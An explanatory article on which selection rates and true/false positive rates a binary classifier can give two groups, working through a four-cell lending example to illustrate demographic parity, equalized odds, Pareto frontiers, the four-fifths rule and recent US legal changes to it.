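# Which Positive Rates and Error Rates Can a Binary Classifier Give Two Groups? The Pareto Frontier Under Fairness Constraints

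## What rates does a classifier give each group, and what is a trade-off between them?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use one to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to recommend or withhold a treatment, and courts to mark defendants as high-risk or low-risk. The rule uses features of the case (income, lab results, past convictions) to predict a label that nobody can observe yet, such as whether the borrower would repay. Even a rule designed without groups in mind may accept a larger share of one sex, race or income group than of another, or make more of its mistakes in one of them. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite the well-known case of a tool for predicting reoffending that wrongly flagged Black defendants at twice the rate of White defendants.

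The study of such differences is called group fairness. Specialists in educational testing worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023). A designer who wants to bring two groups' rates closer together can achieve only some combinations of rates, and many of those reduce accuracy.

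### The rates

Once the true labels are known, each decision has one of four outcomes. An accepted person is a true positive if their label is positive and a false positive if it is negative. A rejected person is a false negative if their label is positive and a true negative if it is negative. Each group has its own confusion matrix, which lists how many people have each outcome.

The selection rate, or positive rate, is the share of a group that the classifier accepts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's actual positives that it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the group's actual negatives that it accepts. Each of these rates determines its complement. The negative rate is one minus the selection rate, the false negative rate is one minus the TPR, and the true negative rate is one minus the FPR. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the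 label.

The base rate is different in kind, because it belongs to the group and not to the classifier. It is the share of the group whose true label is positive, whatever anyone decides about them. It ties the other rates together:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

So a group's base rate, TPR and FPR fix every other proportion in its confusion matrix.

The "positive" outcome can be a bad one. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give the example of parole, where the positive outcome is usually a new crime. A false positive in parole harms the person, while a false positive in lending means giving a loan to someone who will not repay it.

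All these rates describe a population, which the theory treats as a fixed probability distribution over features, labels and groups. *Classification* points out that this assumes the decision does not change the outcome. The assumption fails if a school flags a student as likely to drop out and then steps in to help.

### Scores, and who gets to see the group

The score of a case is the probability of a positive label given its features. A cell is a set of inputs that a classifier cannot distinguish or treats alike. A threshold rule accepts everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off. If the only goal is accuracy, the best cut-off is 1/2, because accepting a person with score 0.6 is right six times in ten, while accepting a person with score 0.4 is right only four times in ten.

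The cut-off is different for other goals. Suppose a correct acceptance brings a gain of g, a mistaken one brings a loss of c, and a rejection brings neither. Accepting then has a positive expected gain whenever the score exceeds c / (g + c). *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, which puts the cut-off at one third. *Classification* gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, which puts the cut-off at 6/7.

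A group-aware rule may use group membership as an input when it makes a decision, and a group-blind rule may not. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024), a designer may use group labels to train a group-blind rule, but the finished rule takes only the other features as input. Rules are usually made group-blind because of laws or contracts, and Hou and Zhang cite the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions. A group-blind rule's decisions can still closely track group membership, because the other features often predict it. For instance, a long browsing history can predict gender fairly well even though no single site does.

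A randomised classifier may accept a given input with a probability between 0 and 1. Wilms and Heitz write a 40 percent chance of acceptance as a decision value of 0.4. Allowing randomisation makes the mathematics much simpler. With four cells there are only 16 deterministic group-blind rules, which give 16 isolated combinations of rates. Choosing between two rules at random, with different probabilities, gives every combination on the straight line between theirs. Hou and Zhang describe the randomised classifiers as the convex hull of the deterministic ones, which is the set of all mixtures of them.

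### Two groups and four cells

In this example, groups A and B have 100 people each. The features sort everyone into four cells, and each cell has the same score in both groups. The groups differ only in how many members fall in each cell.

| Score of the cell | A: people | A: positives | A: negatives | B: people | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
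| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

With no fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts the cells with scores 0.8 and 0.6 and rejects the other two. It gives the groups these rates:

| Quantity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60/100 = 0.60 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 70/100 = 0.70 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
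| True positive rate | 50/60 = 0.83 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 20/40 = 0.50 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| Positives among the accepted | 50/70 = 0.71 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Positives among the rejected | 10/30 = 0.33 | 20/70 = 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/100 = 0.70 |

The rule is group-blind, and knowing a person's group would not improve any single prediction, since the cell already contains all the available information about the label. Yet a person who would repay has a 1/2 chance of getting a loan in group B and a 5/6 chance in group A. This is because the rule rejects two cells that contain half of B's actual positives but only a sixth of A's, as the first table shows.

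The selection rates also depend on the choice of accuracy as the goal. With a cut-off of one third, the best rule would accept three cells, and the selection rates would be 0.90 and 0.60. The lender who needs a cut-off of 6/7 would reject everyone, which equalises every rate but is useless.

### Four standards of equality

Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal across groups. In the example they are 0.40 apart.

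*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that take the true label into account. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR, so that among people with the same label, group membership makes no difference to the chance of acceptance. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. Hardt and colleagues intended it for cases where the positive label is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay must then have the same chance of getting the loan in both groups, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. In the example, the TPRs differ by 0.33 and so do the FPRs, so the classifier fails equal opportunity and both conditions of equalized odds.

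Predictive parity holds when the share of actual positives among the accepted is the same in both groups, and likewise among the rejected. Garg and colleagues note that many authors compare only the accepted, so results about "predictive parity" do not always use the same definition. The example comes closest to meeting this standard, with a gap between the groups of about 0.05 among the accepted and about 0.05 among the rejected. The gaps exist even though each score corresponds to the same share of actual positives in both groups. A's accepted members are mostly in the 0.8 cell and B's are mostly in the 0.6 cell, and the yes-or-no decision does not distinguish between the two cells.

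### Achievable points and the Pareto frontier

The achievable region is the set of all rate combinations that some classifier attains on a given population with given features. A desired combination, such as a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, may lie outside this region.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an extreme case in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* that shows why the definition is needed. Suppose the features carry no information about either the label or the group. Then any rule that uses only those features accepts actual positives and actual negatives of both groups at the same rate, so the TPR equals the FPR and the wish list cannot be achieved. When they left the achievability requirement out of their calculation on benchmark datasets, the computed optimum was an accuracy very close to 1 at every level of fairness. The trade-off vanished because the calculation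 then allowed the rates of a perfect predictor.

One achievable point dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. Moving from one point on the frontier to another means gaining on one aim and losing on another, which is called a trade-off.

Suppose the aims are high accuracy and a small gap in selection rates. The example's original rule has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.40. A group-aware version also accepts B's members in the 0.4 cell while still rejecting A's. This raises B's selection rate to 0.60 and shrinks the gap to 0.10. The 30 newly accepted people include 12 positives and 18 negatives, so the number of correct decisions falls from 140 to 134 out of 200, and accuracy falls to 0.67. Neither rule dominates the other, because the original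 is more accurate and the new one has a smaller gap.

A designer could instead get the 30 extra acceptances from B's bottom cell, by accepting each of its 40 members with probability 0.75. The gap is again 0.10, but the extra acceptances include on average 6 positives and 24 negatives, and accuracy drops to 0.61. This rule is dominated, because the same gap is possible with an accuracy of 0.67. A loss of accuracy is evidence of a real trade-off only when the rule with that loss lies on the frontier.

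### Three frontiers with one name

So far the axes have been accuracy and disparity. Researchers also plot frontiers on quite different axes, and conclusions about one frontier may not hold for another.

A rate-against-rate frontier puts one group's selection rate on each axis. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) describes lending policies by the rate at which they select each group, and *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) treats demographic parity as a pair of equal rates. The unconstrained rule in the example is at (0.70, 0.30). A group-aware rule can reach any pair, while a group-blind rule can reach only the pairs in a lens-shaped region around the diagonal. The whole edge of the region is informative because it gives the highest and lowest rate one group can have once the other group's rate is fixed. A Pareto frontier in the usual sense would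 be less useful here, since if more acceptances were always better for both groups, it would contain only the rule that accepts everyone. The same kind of plot works with true or false positive rates on the axes. The related ROC curve shows a single group's pairs of FPR and TPR as the threshold on a score varies.

An error-against-error frontier has one group's error rate on each axis. Liang and colleagues define a group's error as its average loss, where the loss can count all mistakes or only some, such as false positives. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) also uses pairs of group risks. *What is Fair?* (2019) plots accuracies instead of errors, with strict equality on the diagonal. It warns that requiring strict equality can leave both groups with lower accuracy than they could have had.

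In the ordering that Liang and colleagues use, one pair of errors beats another if neither group's error is higher and the gap between them is no wider, with at least one strict improvement. They call the set of unbeaten points the fairness-accuracy frontier, and it can be larger than the ordinary Pareto frontier. In their example, the best use of a two-valued score misclassifies 1/4 of the Red group and 1/3 of the Blue group. If a designer replaces half of all the decisions with coin tosses, the errors rise to 3/8 and 5/12, and the gap falls from 1/12 to 1/24. Both groups are worse off, so the ordinary Pareto frontier excludes the new point, but the fairness-accuracy frontier includes it because no available rule has lower errors with so small a gap. Liang and colleagues defend counting such a point as optimal on the grounds that some people do choose this way, and they cite an experiment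 in which 31 percent of subjects preferred more equal allocations that left everyone with less. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines both frontiers and lets the loss that measures fairness differ from the loss that measures accuracy.

The two modified rules above illustrate a performance-against-disparity frontier. One axis shows overall performance across both groups, and the other shows some measure of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues define the "fairness Pareto frontier" as the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach while its disparity stays under a given limit. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) has a "fair Pareto frontier" of the same kind. Wilms and Heitz replace accuracy with the decision maker's utility and allow a wide range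 of disparity measures.

In the example, accuracy trades off against the gap in selection rates, but the two groups' errors do not trade off against each other. The unconstrained rule misclassifies 30 percent of each group. No rule based on these cells does better for either group, and the gap between the two errors is zero, so the error-against-error frontier is a single point. On the plot of accuracy against the gap in selection rates, the same rule has the largest gap of any point on the frontier, and every step towards demographic parity lowers accuracy. One such step, accepting B's third cell, closes most of the gap in selection rates but raises B's error from 0.30 to 0.36 while A's stays at 0.30. By the ordering of Liang and colleagues, this step makes both accuracy and fairness worse.

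## Which pairs of selection rates can one classifier give two groups?

Selection rates do not depend on the true labels. The distribution of each group's members across the cells limits which selection rates a group-blind rule can give. The running example has the following distribution.

| Score of the cell | Share of A | Share of B | B's share ÷ A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
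| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

### Adding up the cells

If a group-blind rule accepts the 0.8 cell, A's selection rate goes up by 0.4 and B's by 0.1, and there is no way to get one increase without the other. So each cell is a vector, here (0.4, 0.1), and a rule that accepts several cells has the sum of their vectors as its pair of selection rates. A rule that accepts a cell with probability 0.5 adds half the vector. In general:

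selection rate of A = sum over cells of (share of A in the cell) × (probability of accepting the cell)

The same formula holds for B, with B's shares and the same acceptance probabilities. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) derives a slightly more general form that also covers a classifier that receives only a transformed version of the original features.

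The 16 deterministic rules give only 15 different pairs, because accepting the 0.8 and 0.2 cells gives the same pair, (0.5, 0.5), as accepting the 0.6 and 0.4 cells. With randomisation, the possible pairs form a polygon with eight corners. Two corners are (0, 0), where the rule rejects everyone, and (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. Above the diagonal, where B has the higher rate, the corners are (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.9). Their mirror images below the diagonal are (0.4, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.6). The other seven deterministic pairs lie inside the polygon. The polygon covers exactly half of the unit square, and no group-blind rule can give a pair outside it.

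Some of these properties hold for every population. The region is convex because a designer can mix any two rules at random. It contains the diagonal because a rule can ignore the features and accept everyone with the same probability. It is also symmetric about (0.5, 0.5), because reversing every decision turns the pair (a, b) into (1 − a, 1 − b). Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges*, use the same symmetry for sums of this kind and call a region built by adding finitely many vectors a zonotope. The mirror symmetry across the diagonal is specific to the example, where B's shares are A's shares in reverse order.

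### The boundary ranks cells by group

Suppose a designer wants the highest possible selection rate for B while A's stays at 0.3. Accepting only the 0.6 cell gives A this rate but gives B a rate of only 0.2. The 0.2 cell contains four times as large a share of B as of A. If the designer adds this whole cell and drops a third of the 0.6 cell, A's rate is unchanged and B's rises to 0.53. Replacing the rest of the 0.6 cell with the 0.4 cell raises B's rate to 0.7. No further swap helps, because the accepted cells now all have a higher ratio of B's share to A's share than the rejected ones. The pair (0.3, 0.7) is a corner of the polygon.

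The same argument works for any rate of A. Accepting cells in descending order of the ratio until A reaches its rate gives the highest rate for B, and accepting them in ascending order gives the lowest. If accepting all of the last cell would push A above its rate, the classifier randomises within that cell. With A's rate at 0.5, for example, B's rate can be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are "this person belongs to A" and "this person belongs to B", and accepting someone amounts to guessing B. A's selection rate is then the test's false positive rate and B's is its true positive rate, where "positive" means belonging to B, not repaying a loan. The lemma gives the test with the highest true positive rate for each false positive rate. This test guesses B whenever the ratio of the two probabilities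 is above a cut-off. So the upper boundary of the polygon is the ROC curve of the best possible test for group membership. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) plots false negatives in place of true positives, so the optimal ROC curve becomes the lower boundary of the region.

*Optimal Decision Rules for Simple Hypothesis Testing under General Criterion* (Dulek, Ozturk and Gezici, 2018) gives two examples that also have four cells. A receiver guesses whether a sender transmitted a 0 or a 1 from the outputs of two noisy channels, so the cells are the readings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The region has twice as many corners as the readings have distinct likelihood ratios. When the channels have different error rates, all four ratios differ and the region has eight corners. When the channels are identical, 01 and 10 have the same ratio and the region has six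 corners.

Dulek and colleagues also prove that every corner comes from a deterministic rule, and that any other point can be reached by mixing at most three such rules. Points in the interior can be the best choice when the goal is not a weighted sum of errors. In the example with identical channels, they minimise a cost for a decision maker who misjudges probabilities. The lowest cost is 0.190 without randomisation, 0.042 with a mixture of two rules and 0.040 with a mixture of three.

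With three or more groups, there is no single ratio to rank the cells by. A corner comes from giving each group a positive or negative weight and accepting the cells where the weighted sum of the groups' shares is above zero. Dai and Feinberg do this for six cells and three measures, with weights of 7/5, 1 and −8/5. Three cells have positive sums and the other three have negative sums, so accepting the first three gives a corner of a three-dimensional region. With two groups, giving B a weight of 1 and A a weight of −k means accepting exactly the cells whose ratio is above k, which is the same rule as before.

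### The largest possible gap

Adding a cell with a ratio above 1 raises B's rate more than A's, while adding one with a ratio below 1 raises A's rate more. The gap in B's favour is therefore largest when the classifier accepts exactly the cells where B has the larger share. In the example, these are the 0.4 and 0.2 cells, which give (0.3, 0.7) and a gap of 0.4. Accepting only the other two cells gives (0.7, 0.3), with the same gap in A's favour.

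This maximum is called the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. *FairSHAP* (2025) defines it as the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the shares of the two groups that fall in the set. With finitely many cells, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, which here is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) describe it as the length of the longest vertical line on the plot that fits in the lower half of the region, between the diagonal and the boundary. In the example, the line runs from (0.7, 0.7) down to (0.7, 0.3).

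Randomisation cannot widen the gap beyond this, since a mixture of rules has a gap between the smallest and largest of theirs. The distance is therefore an upper bound on the disparity of every group-blind classifier, whatever label it predicts and however it is trained. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates this bound to how well the features predict group membership, measured by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. The lowest achievable rate is (1 − total variation) / 2, or 0.3 in the example. Guessing A for the top two cells and B for the bottom two achieves this, misclassifying 30 people in each group. If the features predicted group membership no better than a coin toss, the distance would be zero and every group-blind rule would satisfy demographic parity.

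*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) proves the same upper bound and uses it to repair data before training. The repair alters the recorded features until the groups' distributions are close enough. The method looks for the smallest such alteration, because a model's performance can change by at most the total variation distance between the original and repaired data. In the example, putting 25 people from each group in every cell would reduce the largest possible gap to zero, but it would mean moving 20 of A's members and 20 of B's, a fifth of everyone, into cells that don't match their original features.

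The example's original rule, which accepts the top two cells to maximize accuracy, is one of the two group-blind rules with the largest possible gap. The most accurate rule doesn't always have the largest gap. It does here partly because the score and the ratio of A's share to B's rank the cells in the same order, so every score threshold is also a threshold on the ratio and gives a pair on the lower boundary. The score of 1/2, where accepting stops improving accuracy, also happens to separate the cells where A has the larger share from those where B does. If the cell most typical of A had a middling score, the most accurate rule could give a pair well inside the polygon.

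### When randomisation is unnecessary

A bank that does not want to decide loans by lottery can avoid it if the features divide people finely enough. The relevant result is Lyapunov's convexity theorem.

The theorem concerns a function that assigns several quantities to every set of inputs, here the share of A and the share of B in the set. An atom is a set with a positive share in which every subset has either all of that share or none of it. The cells of the example are atoms because a deterministic rule must select all of a cell or none of it. Income measured exactly on an idealised continuous scale has no atoms, because any range of incomes that contains some people can be split into smaller ranges that each contain fewer. According to the theorem, the set of achievable pairs is always compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary. If there are no atoms, it is also convex.

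With continuous features, deterministic rules fill the whole region, so lotteries add nothing. Dai and Feinberg trace the corresponding statement about rules to Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, who proved in the early 1950s that a deterministic rule can replace any randomised one without changing the rates, provided that there are finitely many possible decisions and no atoms. If a bank wants to accept 40 percent of a cell, it can accept a subset that contains exactly 40 percent of the cell's A members and exactly 40 percent of its B members. The theorem guarantees that this subset exists, but the subset may not make sense as a lending policy, because it might consist of many narrow, scattered income ranges.

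With atoms, deterministic rules cannot reach some selection rates even for a single group. In one of Dai and Feinberg's examples, three atoms contain 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35 of the total, so a deterministic rule can select 0.45 or 0.55 of it but nothing in between. In the four-cell example, the only deterministic rules with equal selection rates are the two that give (0.5, 0.5) and the two that accept nobody or everybody. To accept 70 percent of each group, a bank would have to randomise. It could accept everyone in the 0.8 and 0.2 cells and each member of the other two with probability 0.4.

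The holes matter less when every cell is small. Because there are only two rates to match, a designer can reach any pair in the polygon by randomising in at most two cells. Replacing the randomisation in each of those cells with a fixed yes-or-no decision changes each group's rate by at most the two cells' share of that group.

The bank could also reach (0.7, 0.7) by accepting everyone in the two middle cells and each person in the outer two with probability 0.4. For most pairs, many rules give the same selection rates. Dai and Feinberg cite Lyapunov's result that, without atoms, only the extreme points of the region come from an essentially unique set of accepted inputs. A pair of selection rates inside the region therefore doesn't determine which individuals get the loans or how many of them will repay.

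### What seeing the group adds

A group-aware rule can give groups A and B any pair of selection rates (a, b) in the unit square. It can do this even if it ignores every other feature, by accepting A's members with probability a and B's with probability b. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) sets up the general case by giving each group its own classifier. Any result possible for one group can then be paired with any result possible for the other, so the achievable combinations form a product set. For selection rates, this set is the unit square because each group's rate can take any value from 0 to 1.

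Group-blind rules can reach every pair in the square, as group-aware rules can, exactly when no feature value occurs in both groups, so that the features reveal the group completely. If the two groups have identical feature distributions, the polygon shrinks to the diagonal. The diagonal is always available, so a designer who only wants equal selection rates does not need to see the group. The group-aware rule from the first section, which accepted B's 0.4 cell but not A's, gave selection rates of (0.7, 0.6). That pair is inside the polygon, so group-blind rules can reach it too, though with lower accuracy.

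### The parity line and the four-fifths band

Demographic parity corresponds to the diagonal of the plot. There are two common ways to relax it. The first, used in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, lets the rates differ by up to a fixed amount, which gives a strip of constant width along the diagonal. The second limits the ratio between the rates, which gives a wedge that starts at (0, 0) and widens.

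The best-known ratio comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. The rule is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

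For two groups, the band lies between the lines b = 0.8a and b = 1.25a. The next table compares it with the polygon.

| A's selection rate | B's rate under group-blind rules | B's rate within the four-fifths band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 to 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 to 0.925 | 0.56 to 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.975 | 0.72 to 1 |

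The original rule, at (0.7, 0.3), has a ratio of 0.43 and is far outside the band. Moving the score cut-off to accept only the top cell gives a ratio of 0.25, and moving it to accept the top three gives 0.67, which is still outside. A rule that accepts people in order of score is in the band only if it accepts everyone in the top three cells and at least 37.5 percent of the bottom one. At 37.5 percent, it selects about 94 percent of A and 75 percent of B. Near the corner (1, 1), the band extends beyond the polygon. For example, accepting all of A and 80 percent of B would meet the four-fifths rule, but only a group-aware rule could do that, because a group-blind rule that accepts all of A accepts every cell, and therefore all of B.

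A ratio test is strict when few people are selected. Rates of 0.05 and 0.03 fail it with a gap of two percentage points, while rates of 1.0 and 0.8 pass with a gap of twenty. The result also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A rule with rates of 0.8 and 0.7 passes, but reversing all its decisions gives rates of 0.2 and 0.3, which fail.

For the same reason, a small total variation distance does not guarantee that a rule passes. If a cell contains 1 percent of A and nobody from B, and the groups are otherwise spread almost identically, the distance is about 0.01, but a rule that accepts only that cell has a ratio of zero. The worst ratio a group-blind rule can produce is that of the most lopsided single cell, which is 0.25 in the earlier example. Every group-blind rule passes only if every cell's ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25.

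Many employers select in stages, and an early stage can make parity permanently unachievable. Suppose a first screening passes only the top two cells. If the second stage is group-blind and has no new features, it can combine only the vectors (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2). Both favour A, so the final ratio can be no better than 0.67. Dai and Feinberg mainly study the general problem of which selection rates remain achievable inside a subset with given shares. For two groups and no atoms, a final pair is achievable after some shortlist with the given pass rates if the pair lies in the region and also lies there after the share of each group that the shortlist excluded is added to it. Under the guidelines, agencies look first at the outcome of the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will usually not examine the separate stages.

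On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), the change took effect on July 31 and will probably have little practical impact on private employers. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw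 Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department's opinion did not change the statute or the regulations, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, and private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact.

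## Which true and false positive rates are achievable, and which can be made equal?

Two rules can accept the same share of a group but differ in how many of the accepted people repay. To tell the rules apart, we must count each cell's positives and negatives separately. When a rule accepts a cell, the cell's positives add to the group's TPR and its negatives add to the group's FPR.

| Score of the cell | Share of A's negatives | Share of A's positives | Share of B's negatives | Share of B's positives |
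|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.2 |

Accepting the 0.8 cell in group A, for example, raises A's FPR by 0.2 and its TPR by 0.533. The cells' contributions add up as they do for selection rates.

### One group's region

Within a group, a threshold on the score gives the highest possible TPR for its FPR. This again follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the hypotheses "will repay" and "will default" in place of the two groups. The best rule accepts cells in descending order of the ratio between their share of the group's positives and their share of its negatives. In A these ratios are 2.67, 1, 0.44 and 0.17 from the highest-scoring cell to the lowest, so the rule accepts cells in order of score. The two orders always agree because the ratio equals score / (1 − score)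 multiplied by (1 − base rate) / base rate, and the second factor is the same for every cell in a group.

Lowering the threshold one cell at a time moves group A's (FPR, TPR) from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.533), (0.5, 0.833) and (0.8, 0.967) to (1, 1). Group B's passes through (0.033, 0.2), (0.167, 0.5) and (0.467, 0.8). These points are the corners of the two groups' ROC curves.

Randomising between two thresholds reaches the points between the corners. Suppose a bank wants an FPR of 0.3 in A. A strict threshold that accepts only the 0.8 cell gives 0.2, and a lenient one that also accepts the 0.6 cell gives 0.5. If the bank uses the strict threshold with probability 2/3 and the lenient one with probability 1/3, the FPR is 0.3 and the TPR is 0.633. The bank then accepts everyone in the 0.8 cell, and accepts each person in the 0.6 cell with probability 1/3. Hardt and colleagues do the same for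 continuous scores. Everyone above the upper cut-off gets the loan, nobody below the lower one does, and people in between get it with a fixed probability.

A designer can reverse every decision, so the ROC curve has a mirror image below the diagonal, reflected through the point (0.5, 0.5). Rules that accept the lowest scores first produce this mirror image. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) state in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's achievable set is exactly the convex hull of the curve and its mirror image. The half below the diagonal is of little practical interest because every rule there does worse than guessing.

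The region would be no larger if the rule used the detailed features behind the score. Hardt and colleagues argue this by taking any rule that uses the features and replacing each applicant's features with those of a random person with the same score and group. The new rule depends only on the score and group, and its rates are the same as the original rule's because the features give no further information about the label once the score and group are known.

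This holds for the true probabilities, but not for just any score a bank might use. *Classification* notes that "ROC curve" has two meanings. In decision theory, it is the best TPR the population allows at each FPR. In machine learning, people also draw the curve for any trained score, and the area under it then shows only what that score can achieve. This area, a common measure of quality, equals the probability that a random positive has a higher score than a random negative, counting ties as half. In the example, it is 0.725 for both groups, but B's curve is higher at low FPRs and A's is higher at high FPRs.

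### Both groups at once

A group-aware rule can achieve any point in A's region together with any point in B's, because it has a separate acceptance probability for each of the four cells in each group, eight in total. A group-blind rule has only four, one per cell, and changing any of them changes the true and false positive rates of both groups.

Suppose a designer wants A at (0.2, 0.533) and B at (0.467, 0.8). A group-aware rule can do this by accepting the top cell from A and the top three cells from B. To put A at that corner, a group-blind rule must accept the 0.8 cell and nothing else, which leaves B at (0.033, 0.2).

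The combinations of rates that group-blind rules can achieve form a zonotope in four dimensions, inside the larger set that group-aware rules can achieve. The zonotope is hard to picture, and estimating its boundary from data is a separate problem. The picture can be reduced to two dimensions by combining the rates into two quantities. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) plots a predictor's overall error against the difference between the groups' TPRs. With finitely many possible inputs, the achievable points form a convex polygon with deterministic rules at its corners. Like the other regions, the polygon is symmetric, and its center is the point with an error of 1/2 and no difference in TPR.

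### Equalized odds is the overlap

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so a group-aware rule can satisfy it at exactly the points that lie in both groups' achievable regions. Hardt and colleagues derive this intersection and show that its upper boundary is the lower of the two ROC curves at each false positive rate.

In the example, A's curve is lower for FPRs below 0.2, and B's is lower for FPRs above 0.467. Between these values the curves coincide, since both follow the line TPR = FPR + 1/3. The upper boundary of the overlap therefore runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.533) and (0.467, 0.8) to (1, 1).

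The population has 100 positives and 100 negatives, so a rule that satisfies equalized odds has an accuracy of (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. Its accuracy is highest along the shared stretch, at 0.667, compared with 0.70 for the unconstrained rule. On that stretch, the rule accepts everyone in A's 0.8 cell and B's top two cells, and rejects everyone in A's bottom two cells and B's bottom one. The acceptance rate varies only in A's 0.6 cell and B's 0.4 cell.

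| Common FPR | Common TPR | Chance of acceptance in A's 0.6 cell | Chance of acceptance in B's 0.4 cell | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.533 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.467 | 0.8 | 8/9 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

B's probability is always 1/9 higher than A's, so at least one group must randomise. The three rows have the same overall accuracy, but they divide the mistakes differently between the groups, and equalized odds gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

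Both groups stay on their own ROC curves here, and the loss comes from using thresholds that do not suit their base rates. Considered alone, group A would do best at (0.5, 0.833) and group B at (0.167, 0.5), and both points lie just outside the stretch that the two curves share.

Equalized odds has a harsher effect where the curves differ. Suppose the bank insists on an FPR of 0.1. B's curve allows a TPR of 0.35, so 14 of its 40 positives get loans. A's curve allows only 0.267, so B's TPR must fall to 0.267, or about 11 of 40. No additional member of A gets a loan as a result. Adjusting decisions after training can't instead raise A's TPR to 0.35 at this FPR. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) explains that randomising a given score moves a group below its ROC curve but never above it.

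Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because if the group with the worst predictions limits everyone, the decision maker has a reason to collect better data about that group. Reich and Vijaykumar point out that more informative features raise the ROC curves and enlarge the overlap, while removing features shrinks it. The incentive can work only if the bank is able to get such data. Until it does, some of B's creditworthy applicants lose loans and nobody in A gains any.

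*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds the same geometry for predictive parity, although the regions have different axes. Every point on the boundary of the overlap is on the boundary of at least one group's region, and typically almost all of these points are strictly inside the other group's region. The long stretch of boundary that the two regions share in the example is therefore unusual.

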